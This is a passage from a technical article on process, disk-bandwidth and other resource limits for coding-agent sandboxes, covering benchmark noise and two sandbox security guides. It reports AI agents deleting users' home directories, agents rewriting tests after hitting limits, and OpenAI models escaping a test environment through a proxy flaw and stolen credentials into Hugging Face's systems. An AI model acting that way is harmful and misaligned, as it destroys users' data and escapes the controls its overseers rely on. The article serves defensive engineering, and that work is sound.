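Yuan and colleagues let only a few sandboxes unpack at a time. With eight at once and 250 MB per second for each, the first eight sandboxes are ready after 4 seconds and the last after 32. The average wait falls from 32 seconds to 18, though the disk does the same total work. In their training runs, an average of 0.31 to 0.39 commands per task hit the 60-second timeout, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 on a Docker server. The two setups also differed in many other ways, including the machine, so the limit on unpacking can't explain the whole difference.

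Another option is to reduce how much each sandbox writes. Huang and colleagues compared unpacking a compressed archive of the code repository and tools in every sandbox with mounting a shared read-only file system that contained them. Unpacking caused about 5.5 times as many disk writes, with a peak rate 3.4 times as high, and extended the whole job from 45 minutes to 79. An operator who sees sandboxes hitting their write caps at startup should try a shared file system before raising the caps. In Firecracker microVMs, a one-time burst allowance can also cover the setup, provided that the sandboxes don't all start together.

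### When an agent mistakes a limit for a bug

A programmer who sees "Resource temporarily unavailable" may remember that the container has a process cap. An agent usually has only the command's output, where the message may be buried under hundreds of lines of failed tests. The agent might rewrite the tests, remove parallel code that works or reinstall a library. After each change, it runs the test suite again and reaches the same cap.

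Automatic judges in programming contests have long reported a separate verdict for each kind of failure. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to test coding agents on whole projects. Of 1,768 submissions, 740 gave wrong answers, 246 exceeded the time limit and 24 exceeded the memory limit. An agent told that it exceeded the time limit knows to look for a faster method rather than a mistake in its logic.

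An agent framework can provide similar information about a sandbox's caps. It can note the "max" count in pids.events before and after each tool call, for the sandbox and its parent. If either count has risen, the framework adds a line to the output:

```
Note: this command reached the sandbox's limit of 1,024 processes and threads.
```

The framework can use the totals in io.pressure to write a similar note about the disk, for example that a command spent 34 of its 40 seconds waiting for data. It has to read these files from outside the sandbox.

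Such notes are useful only if the agent can act on them. Often it can, for example by running the tests with four workers instead of 16 or writing temporary files to memory. Zheng and colleagues built their resource controller on the same idea, that agents can declare how much they need and change their approach when they can't get that much.

### Slow tools and evaluation scores

Limits matter even more when the purpose of the run is to score the agent. Most coding benchmarks give the agent a time limit, so a slower sandbox can turn a success into a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

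gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog post about that work, gives more detail. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six levels of resources and kept the model, framework and tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest setting. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs at the strictest setting and became less common as the limits rose to three times the specified resources.

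The strictest setting in Anthropic's experiment treated each task's resource specification as both a guarantee and a hard limit, according to ZenML's database of case studies on language models in production. This left no room for a burst. For the disk, an operator can separate the guarantee from the limit by combining a weight with a higher cap. The experiment concerned the resources that each task specifies, so it doesn't show by how many points a process cap or bandwidth cap would lower scores.

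A difference of a few points is also hard to detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Depending on which run they picked, the score for the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5, an operator would need about five runs of the whole benchmark under each setting before a 2-point difference reached two standard errors:

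2 × 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.9 points

Comparing one run before a change of caps with one run after it proves very little. Counting refused forks and timeouts takes less work, and these can be traced directly to the limit.

Speed matters most when the agent's task is to make a program faster. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, use the term tool-call fidelity for the degree to which a call in a shared sandbox gives the same result, in the same time, as it would with its full resources reserved. They tested it with AlgoTune, a benchmark that rewards agents for faster versions of algorithms. They took the agents' finished programs for 32 tasks and scored the same programs again under different ways of sharing a host:

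| How sandboxes shared the host | Average change in reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| full reservation, repeated | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| admission whenever measured use was low enough | +77% | 278% |

The third method admitted new sandboxes based on current processor and memory use, then let them compete for resources. It made some programs look much better than they were and others worse. The programs hadn't changed, so these differences were all measurement error. An agent that relies on such measurements may keep a slow program and discard a fast one.

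TideSand avoids most of the error by making tool calls wait before they start. A proxy between the agent and its model holds back any reply that contains a demanding tool call until the host has enough spare capacity. The agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model, and once the call begins, it runs at nearly full speed. The scheduler estimates a call's needs from the highest processor use in the sandbox's last three calls. If that is at least half of the sandbox's limit, the scheduler reserves the whole limit. Li and colleagues report 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as with full reservation, at similar fidelity.

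A bandwidth cap, by contrast, lets a call start at once and slows it while it runs. This doesn't affect an agent that is fixing a bug, as long as the call finishes in time. For an agent that measures speed, the operator could apply TideSand's principle to the disk and delay whole calls when it is busy. However, TideSand manages the bandwidth between processors and memory, and Li and colleagues didn't test disk caps. A simpler choice is to run timed tests on a host where the caps add up to less than the disk can sustain, so that every program faces the same delay.

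Anyone who compares agents should also keep the limits identical and publish them with the scores. A score of 62% under a limit of 256 processes is not comparable with a score of 65% under a limit of 4,096.

### From measurements to limits

Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its time, processor and memory limits by first running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits that didn't affect the results. It has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version. The same approach works for process and bandwidth caps.

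1. **Measure with loose limits.** Run several dozen typical tasks, more than once each, on the type of host that will carry the sandboxes. Give each sandbox a process cap of about 4,096 and keep the parent's caps in place, because trial runs can go wrong too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the smallest model entered a loop and filled the writable disk. Record pids.peak for each run and io.stat every second.

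2. **Add headroom.** For the process cap, double the highest count from a healthy run. If the highest is 412, the result is 824, which an operator might round up to 1,024. For bandwidth, work out how often sandboxes are active and use the calculation for 64 sandboxes as a model. Then check how long the largest normal read or write would take at that rate. If a package installation writes 1.5 GB, it needs about 23 seconds at 66 MB per second, and the time limit on tool calls has to allow for that.

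3. **Test with solutions that are known to work.** Before training, Yan and colleagues check that each task's reference solution passes under the job's own settings and that an empty solution fails. This costs 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. In one such check, a readiness deadline of 120 seconds, which included downloading the image, left 9 of 280 tasks without a result. If a correct solution fails only when the caps are on, the caps are wrong.

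4. **Log every limit event.** Store the rise in pids.events and the time lost in io.pressure with each tool call, along with the command. A list of commands that reached the cap is much more useful than a daily total, because it shows whether one test suite is responsible or many.

5. **Adjust one limit at a time.** When a command reaches the process cap, run it again in a disposable sandbox with twice the cap. An honest program stops at the number it needs, say 600, while a fork bomb fills the larger allowance too. In the first case, the operator can raise the cap or reduce the number of threads.

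The measurements go out of date. Zheng and colleagues found that average processor use on the same tasks differed by a factor of 1.7 between their two models, and a new model may use different tools. A change to the model, the agent framework, the images or the number of host cores is a good reason to repeat the first step.

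## What the caps do not protect against

A sandbox that stays within its process and bandwidth caps can still fill the disk, slow down other sandboxes on the same host, or send a private key to an outsider. Each of these harms needs a different control.

### Full disks and worn-out drives

A bandwidth cap does not limit the total amount a sandbox writes. At 50 MB per second, a sandbox can write 100 GB in about 33 minutes and 4.3 TB in a day. Once the file system is full, the host's databases and logs can't grow and new containers may not start.

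The remedy is a quota, which the file system enforces. On xfs, a project quota covers everything under one directory, whichever user owns the files. If the operator has mounted the file system with project quotas on, these commands limit sandbox-1's directory to 20 GiB and 500,000 files:

```
xfs_quota -x -c 'project -s -p /srv/sandboxes/sandbox-1 101' /srv/sandboxes
xfs_quota -x -c 'limit -p bhard=20g ihard=500000 101' /srv/sandboxes
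```

A write that exceeds the disk quota fails with "No space left on device". The kernel checks the quota when it accepts the data into memory, so the quota limits buffered writes sooner than a bandwidth cap does.

The limit on files matters because ext4 and some other file systems fix the number of inodes at formatting. By default, ext4 creates one inode per 16 KiB, or about 6 million on a 100 GB volume. If the average file is smaller than 16 KiB, as in many package directories, the inodes can run out before the space does. Jolg42 reports in *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps* that the desktop version of OpenAI's Codex produced 54,504 files in one day. They took up 4.9 GB, about 90 KB each, so on ext4 this fault would have used up the space first.

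With Docker's overlay2 storage driver, `--storage-opt size=20G` sets a byte quota, but only if the host keeps its containers on xfs with project quotas. Kubernetes can limit a pod's temporary storage, but it usually measures usage at intervals and removes a pod that has gone over, so a fast writer can exceed the limit. Giving each sandbox its own logical volume or virtual disk sets a firmer limit, as long as the host has enough space for all of them to fill up.

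The caps do not cover container logs. Docker's default log driver saves everything a container's main process prints, and the Docker daemon writes this log outside the sandbox's control group and quota. The log has no size limit unless the operator sets one, for example with `--log-opt max-size=50m`.

A quota doesn't protect the drive from wear, because a program can rewrite the same small file forever. In June 2026, 1996fanrui reported in *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year* that the command-line version of Codex was constantly writing diagnostic messages to a local database. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Codex has a bug that could kill your SSD* gives the total as about 37 TB in 21 days. That averages about 20 MB per second, so a cap of 50 MB per second would not have stopped it. Samsung rates the 1 TB 990 PRO, a common drive, for about 600 TB of writes, according to Classmethod's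 *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?*. At this rate, the drive would reach that total in about 11 months.

Codex deleted old rows almost as fast as it added new ones, so the database hardly grew. In one 15-second window it inserted about 36,000 rows, but the total stayed nearly the same. TuttoTech's *Un bug di OpenAI Codex può danneggiare gli SSD* (2026) explains that the writes were therefore visible only in the drive's wear counters, not in its free space. OpenAI merged three fixes on 23 June that together cut the writes by about 85%. Notebookcheck had suggested redirecting the database to /tmp to keep it in memory, but that works only where /tmp is memory-backed, which it normally isn't on a Mac.

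A bandwidth cap low enough to prevent wear would be too low for ordinary work. Writing 600 TB over five years averages 3.8 MB per second for the whole drive, shared by all its sandboxes. Limiting the total makes more sense. An operator can add up each sandbox's wbytes from io.stat every day and investigate any sandbox that writes more than, say, 100 GB in a day. The sum should include the agent framework, since the Codex logs came from the agent's own software and not from a tool call. Server drives last much longer, but a 3.84 TB drive rated for one full rewrite a day still allows only 44 MB per second on average.

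### Memory, processor time and the network

One process with one thread can use up a host's memory without making any disk requests. The file memory.max limits memory use for the whole sandbox. Processor time also needs its own weight or ceiling, because a fork bomb that has reached its process cap can still keep every core busy.

Network traffic is harder to limit because control groups have no controller for network bandwidth, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2*. They have none for disk space either. Operators usually limit a container's traffic with tc, Linux's traffic-control tool, on the virtual network link between the container and the host. Firecracker can limit network traffic with the same kind of token buckets it uses for disks.

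A network rate limit protects the host's connection from an agent that downloads a huge dataset. It does little to control where the traffic goes. That requires a firewall or a proxy with a list of permitted destinations.

### Network file systems

A sandbox can also read and write large amounts of data without using a disk on the host. One systemd user wanted to throttle a group's traffic to an NFS share, a directory that another machine provides over the network. Poettering (2022) replied in *limiting NFS activity* that systemd's disk settings couldn't do this because NFS involves no block device.

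Poettering added that the kernel probably doesn't attribute NFS traffic to a process, and therefore not to a control group. A limit on the container's network link may not help either. If the host mounts the share and passes the directory to the container, the host's kernel sends the traffic over the host's connection, where it mixes with traffic from every other sandbox.

The most direct remedy is a limit on the file server, if the server can distinguish between the sandboxes. In a microVM, the guest can mount the share itself, so its traffic passes through a virtual network device that the host can limit. The operator can also replace the share with remote block storage, which appears on the host as a disk with a device number, so io.max applies to it. However, remote drives also use processor time that is easy to overlook.

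### Kernel work that no sandbox pays for

The kernel often hands a program's slow jobs to its own worker threads. Disk encryption and file compression can work this way. Heo notes that the root group contains resource consumption that the kernel can't associate with any other group. A sandbox may therefore cause work that takes time from its neighbours without counting against its own limits.

In *i-NVMe*, Lee, Yeom and Kim measured how large this effect can be with NVMe over TCP, which lets a server use a solid-state drive in another machine over an ordinary network. For each processor core, the driver has a worker thread that wraps disk requests in network packets and unpacks the replies. The thread runs at high priority, and it took almost half of a core when requests came fast enough.

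In one experiment, two to eight containers shared one core, each with an equal quota of processor time. One container, the victim, only did calculations. The others did calculations and sent small reads and writes to the remote drive. Despite the quotas, the victim took up to 1.92 times as long to finish, because the kernel didn't count the worker's time against the containers that caused it. Handling the network packets also interrupted whichever container was running, so another container's traffic could use up part of the victim's quota.

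Lee and colleagues first tried to fix the accounting by timing the worker's sending and receiving, identifying which container had made each request, and subtracting the time from that container's quota. This reduced the victim's slowdown only from a factor of 1.57 to 1.41. The busy containers got less time for their own programs, but the worker still ran before everything else and could use the time this freed.

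So they also limited the worker. When it has used its allowance for the current scheduling period, it stops taking requests for a while. The allowance grows as long as the victims get their full quotas and shrinks when they don't. In tests with one busy container and up to seven victims, the slowdown stayed below 7%, compared with up to 65% on the unmodified system. Throughput fell only slightly. With the same total processor time, a program that had made 40,000 requests per second still made at least 38,600.

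A worse side effect of pausing the worker in one stretch was that the slowest 0.01% of requests took over 58 milliseconds, up from 13 with the standard driver. Splitting the pause into 32 short pieces reduced this to about 20 milliseconds, but throughput fell with more than 16 pieces.

The remedy requires changes to the kernel's scheduler and storage driver, and the researchers built it on Linux 5.4, so most operators can't just turn it on. A request cap may give much of the same protection. The slowdown grew with the number of requests, and the lightest load in the tests was 10,000 per second from each busy container. With riops and wiops set to 1,000 for the remote drive, a sandbox could cause much less work for the driver. Lee and colleagues didn't test io.max, however. Requests from many capped sandboxes also add up, so the parent group needs a request cap as well.

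Other research has shown that programs can deliberately evade this kind of accounting, so an operator who runs hostile code shouldn't treat a sandbox's counters as a complete record of its load on the host.

### Locks and tables in a shared kernel

Some shared parts of the kernel have no controller. A lock lets only one processor at a time change a data structure, and if one sandbox's requests keep the lock busy, the others wait. No file in the control group records whose requests caused the wait. Shared tables can also fill up. The host's firewall often keeps a table of every connection it forwards for the containers, and once that table is full, the kernel drops new connections from all of them.

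Development tools can accidentally exhaust another per-user limit. Many tools ask the kernel to watch source files for changes, and the kernel limits the number of watches per user ID. Containers that share a user ID on the host therefore share one limit, as they do with RLIMIT_NPROC, and one large project can use all the watches.

According to Heo, a user who controls part of the control group tree may by default create any number of groups in it, nested to any depth. The operator can limit the number with cgroup.max.descendants.

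The page cache is also shared. In *Tackling Performance and Security Issues for Cloud Storage Systems*, Kang (2022) concludes that control groups aren't sufficient for controlling disk I/O because groups still compete in the kernel's storage software. Badly chosen settings can slow neighbouring programs when memory is in heavy use. Kang proposes a separate limit on how much page cache each group may hold, whereas Linux's ordinary memory limit covers a group's cached files and its programs' memory together.

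Operators can raise some of these limits or divide them by user ID, but they can't do so for every lock. Giving each sandbox its own kernel is a more thorough solution. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, classifies sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel, rely on a language runtime or run on a dedicated kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product of the last type, which gives every agent its own microVM.

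A guest kernel has its own locks, connection table and file watches, so an agent that exhausts them harms only itself. The guest kernel also improves accounting, because its worker threads run on the microVM's virtual processors. These are ordinary threads in the sandbox's control group on the host, so the host charges their work to the sandbox, whatever the work is for.

MicroVMs still share parts of the host. Their virtual disks may be files on one host file system with one journal, and the host's kernel handles every packet and disk request that leaves a guest. The microVMs also compete for the processor's caches and the drive's internal resources. Each guest kernel needs its own memory, so a host can usually hold fewer microVMs than containers.

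### Too many sandboxes within their limits

An operator can set every cap sensibly and still overload the host by starting too many sandboxes. A cap on the parent group keeps the host's services running, but the sandboxes still share limited capacity and may all become too slow to use.

Weights do not protect against too many busy sandboxes either. On a disk that reads 2,000 MB per second, ten busy sandboxes with equal weights get 200 MB per second each, but a hundred get only 20. Tool calls then begin to time out, and the retries add to the load.

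Admission control prevents this by making a new sandbox wait until the host has room for it. The operator needs an estimate of what a typical working sandbox uses, which the measurements for choosing caps already provide. The example below leaves out what the operator has set aside for the host.

| Resource | Available to sandboxes | Typical use by one sandbox | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| disk reads | 1,600 MB/s | 25 MB/s | 64 |
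| tasks | 24,000 | 400 | 60 |
| memory | 112 GiB | 2 GiB | 56 |
| processor cores | 22 | 0.5 | 44 |

This host should admit 44 sandboxes, and the 45th should wait in a queue or go to another machine. A calculation based only on the disk would have given 64.

Admitting sandboxes whenever the host looks idle is risky, because several that are waiting for their models may start work at the same time. Reserving enough capacity for each sandbox's typical use avoids most of this risk. The operator can also apply the admission check to individual tool calls, as TideSand does, which lets more sandboxes stay open while limiting how many work at once.

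### Theft and damage within the caps

Security engineers distinguish availability (the system keeps working), confidentiality (secrets stay secret) and integrity (nobody changes or destroys data without permission). Process and bandwidth caps protect availability, mainly that of the host and the other sandboxes.

Stealing data takes very few resources. An SSH private key can be a few hundred bytes long, so one process can read it with one disk request and send it in one packet. In the litellm incident, a process cap would have contained the fork bomb without stopping the malware from stealing credentials. The cap might also have delayed the malware's discovery, because the engineer started investigating after his machine froze. This is a good reason to send an alert when a sandbox reaches its cap, not just log the event.

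The caps also don't stop an agent from deleting data. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model tried to create a temporary directory by redirecting the variable that holds the home directory's path, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A single process can do this, and the disk traffic is mostly metadata, which a bandwidth cap on a recent kernel doesn't limit. A sandbox that can't write outside the project helps protect other files, and backups help protect the project itself. Sottiaux says the deletions usually happened with full access on and no sandbox. Working without a sandbox may be common, since *SideKernel* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents do so.

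An agent can also attack other systems without exceeding the caps. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, traces the route from public disclosures. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that was their only permitted way out, then used stolen credentials to move through Hugging Face's systems. Neither a process cap nor a bandwidth cap would have blocked either step. Coder sells development environments, so the author has an interest in better sandboxes, but the two weak points are clear enough.

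A kernel exploit can let an attacker remove the caps. In a container, the agent's programs call the same kernel that enforces pids.max and io.max, so an attacker who controls that kernel can change any limit on the host. In a microVM, the attacker first controls only the guest kernel, and the host's limits on the virtual machine monitor still apply.

### Resource limits in two guides to agent sandboxes

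NVIDIA's guidance does not include a limit on processes or disk traffic among its mandatory or recommended controls. The three mandatory controls block network connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project's workspace and writes to configuration files. The block on configuration files applies even inside the workspace, because an agent's settings can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox.

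*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a more recent project by georgebuilds, describes itself as a shared way to score and compare products. It makes resource limits one of seven layers of defence and lists seven threats, including denial of service by fork bombs, memory exhaustion or full disks. TechRadar dates the project to March 2026. The table matches NVIDIA's controls to the taxonomy's layers, though only approximately.

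| Taxonomy layer | NVIDIA: mandatory | NVIDIA: recommended |
|---|---|---|
| compute isolation | – | a separate kernel; sandbox the whole editor |
| resource limits | – | – |
| file system | no writes outside the workspace or to configuration files | no reads outside the workspace |
| network | only known destinations | – |
| credentials | – | keep secrets out of the agent's environment |
| control of actions | – | user approval for every exception |
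| logging and audit | – | – |

The two differ mostly because they address different dangers. NVIDIA chose its mandatory controls to stop the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible, and an attacker who can steal credentials has little reason to crash the machine. Its post also excludes harm from inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A test suite that accidentally starts 40,000 processes therefore falls largely outside its scope. That priority seems reasonable on a developer's own laptop, where a fork bomb only forces a restart. On a host with 64 sandboxes, however, resource limits should be mandatory because a fork bomb can destroy the work of 64 people.

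Other recent designs are also split on whether to include resource limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) mentions control groups as a sandboxing technique, but its examples of explicit limits for agents cover files, network access, environment variables and credentials. Docker's five isolation layers for its microVMs don't include resource limits either. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, does include resource control among the purposes of its seven layers.

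The taxonomy helps identify gaps in protection. In one of georgebuilds' examples, a developer combines Claude Code's local sandbox with nono, another local sandbox, which provides some protection at every layer except resource limits. On Linux, starting the agent in a systemd scope with `TasksMax` would partly fill that gap.

The scores for resource limits in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* are not fully reliable. AST rates the strength of control groups at 3 out of 4 and a virtual machine's fixed allocation of processors, memory and disk space at 4. But a fixed allocation doesn't limit disk bandwidth, so a microVM with the top score can still saturate the host's disk. AST also gives a single score for all resource limits, so a sandbox with only a memory limit may look as well protected as one with every cap set.

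The rules also treat host-enforced limits as independent of the isolation boundary between sandbox and host. That is correct for a microVM but not for a container, where the same kernel provides both. A 3 also requires a control that not even the operator can weaken during a session, but an operator can raise pids.max or io.max at any time. By the taxonomy's definitions, control groups fit a 2 better.

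TechRadar adds that nearly all of the product scores are inferred from documentation rather than from tests. It also points out that no layer covers the response to a containment failure, such as a kill switch. An operator can fill both gaps for the resource layer by testing the caps in a disposable sandbox and rehearsing the use of cgroup.kill.
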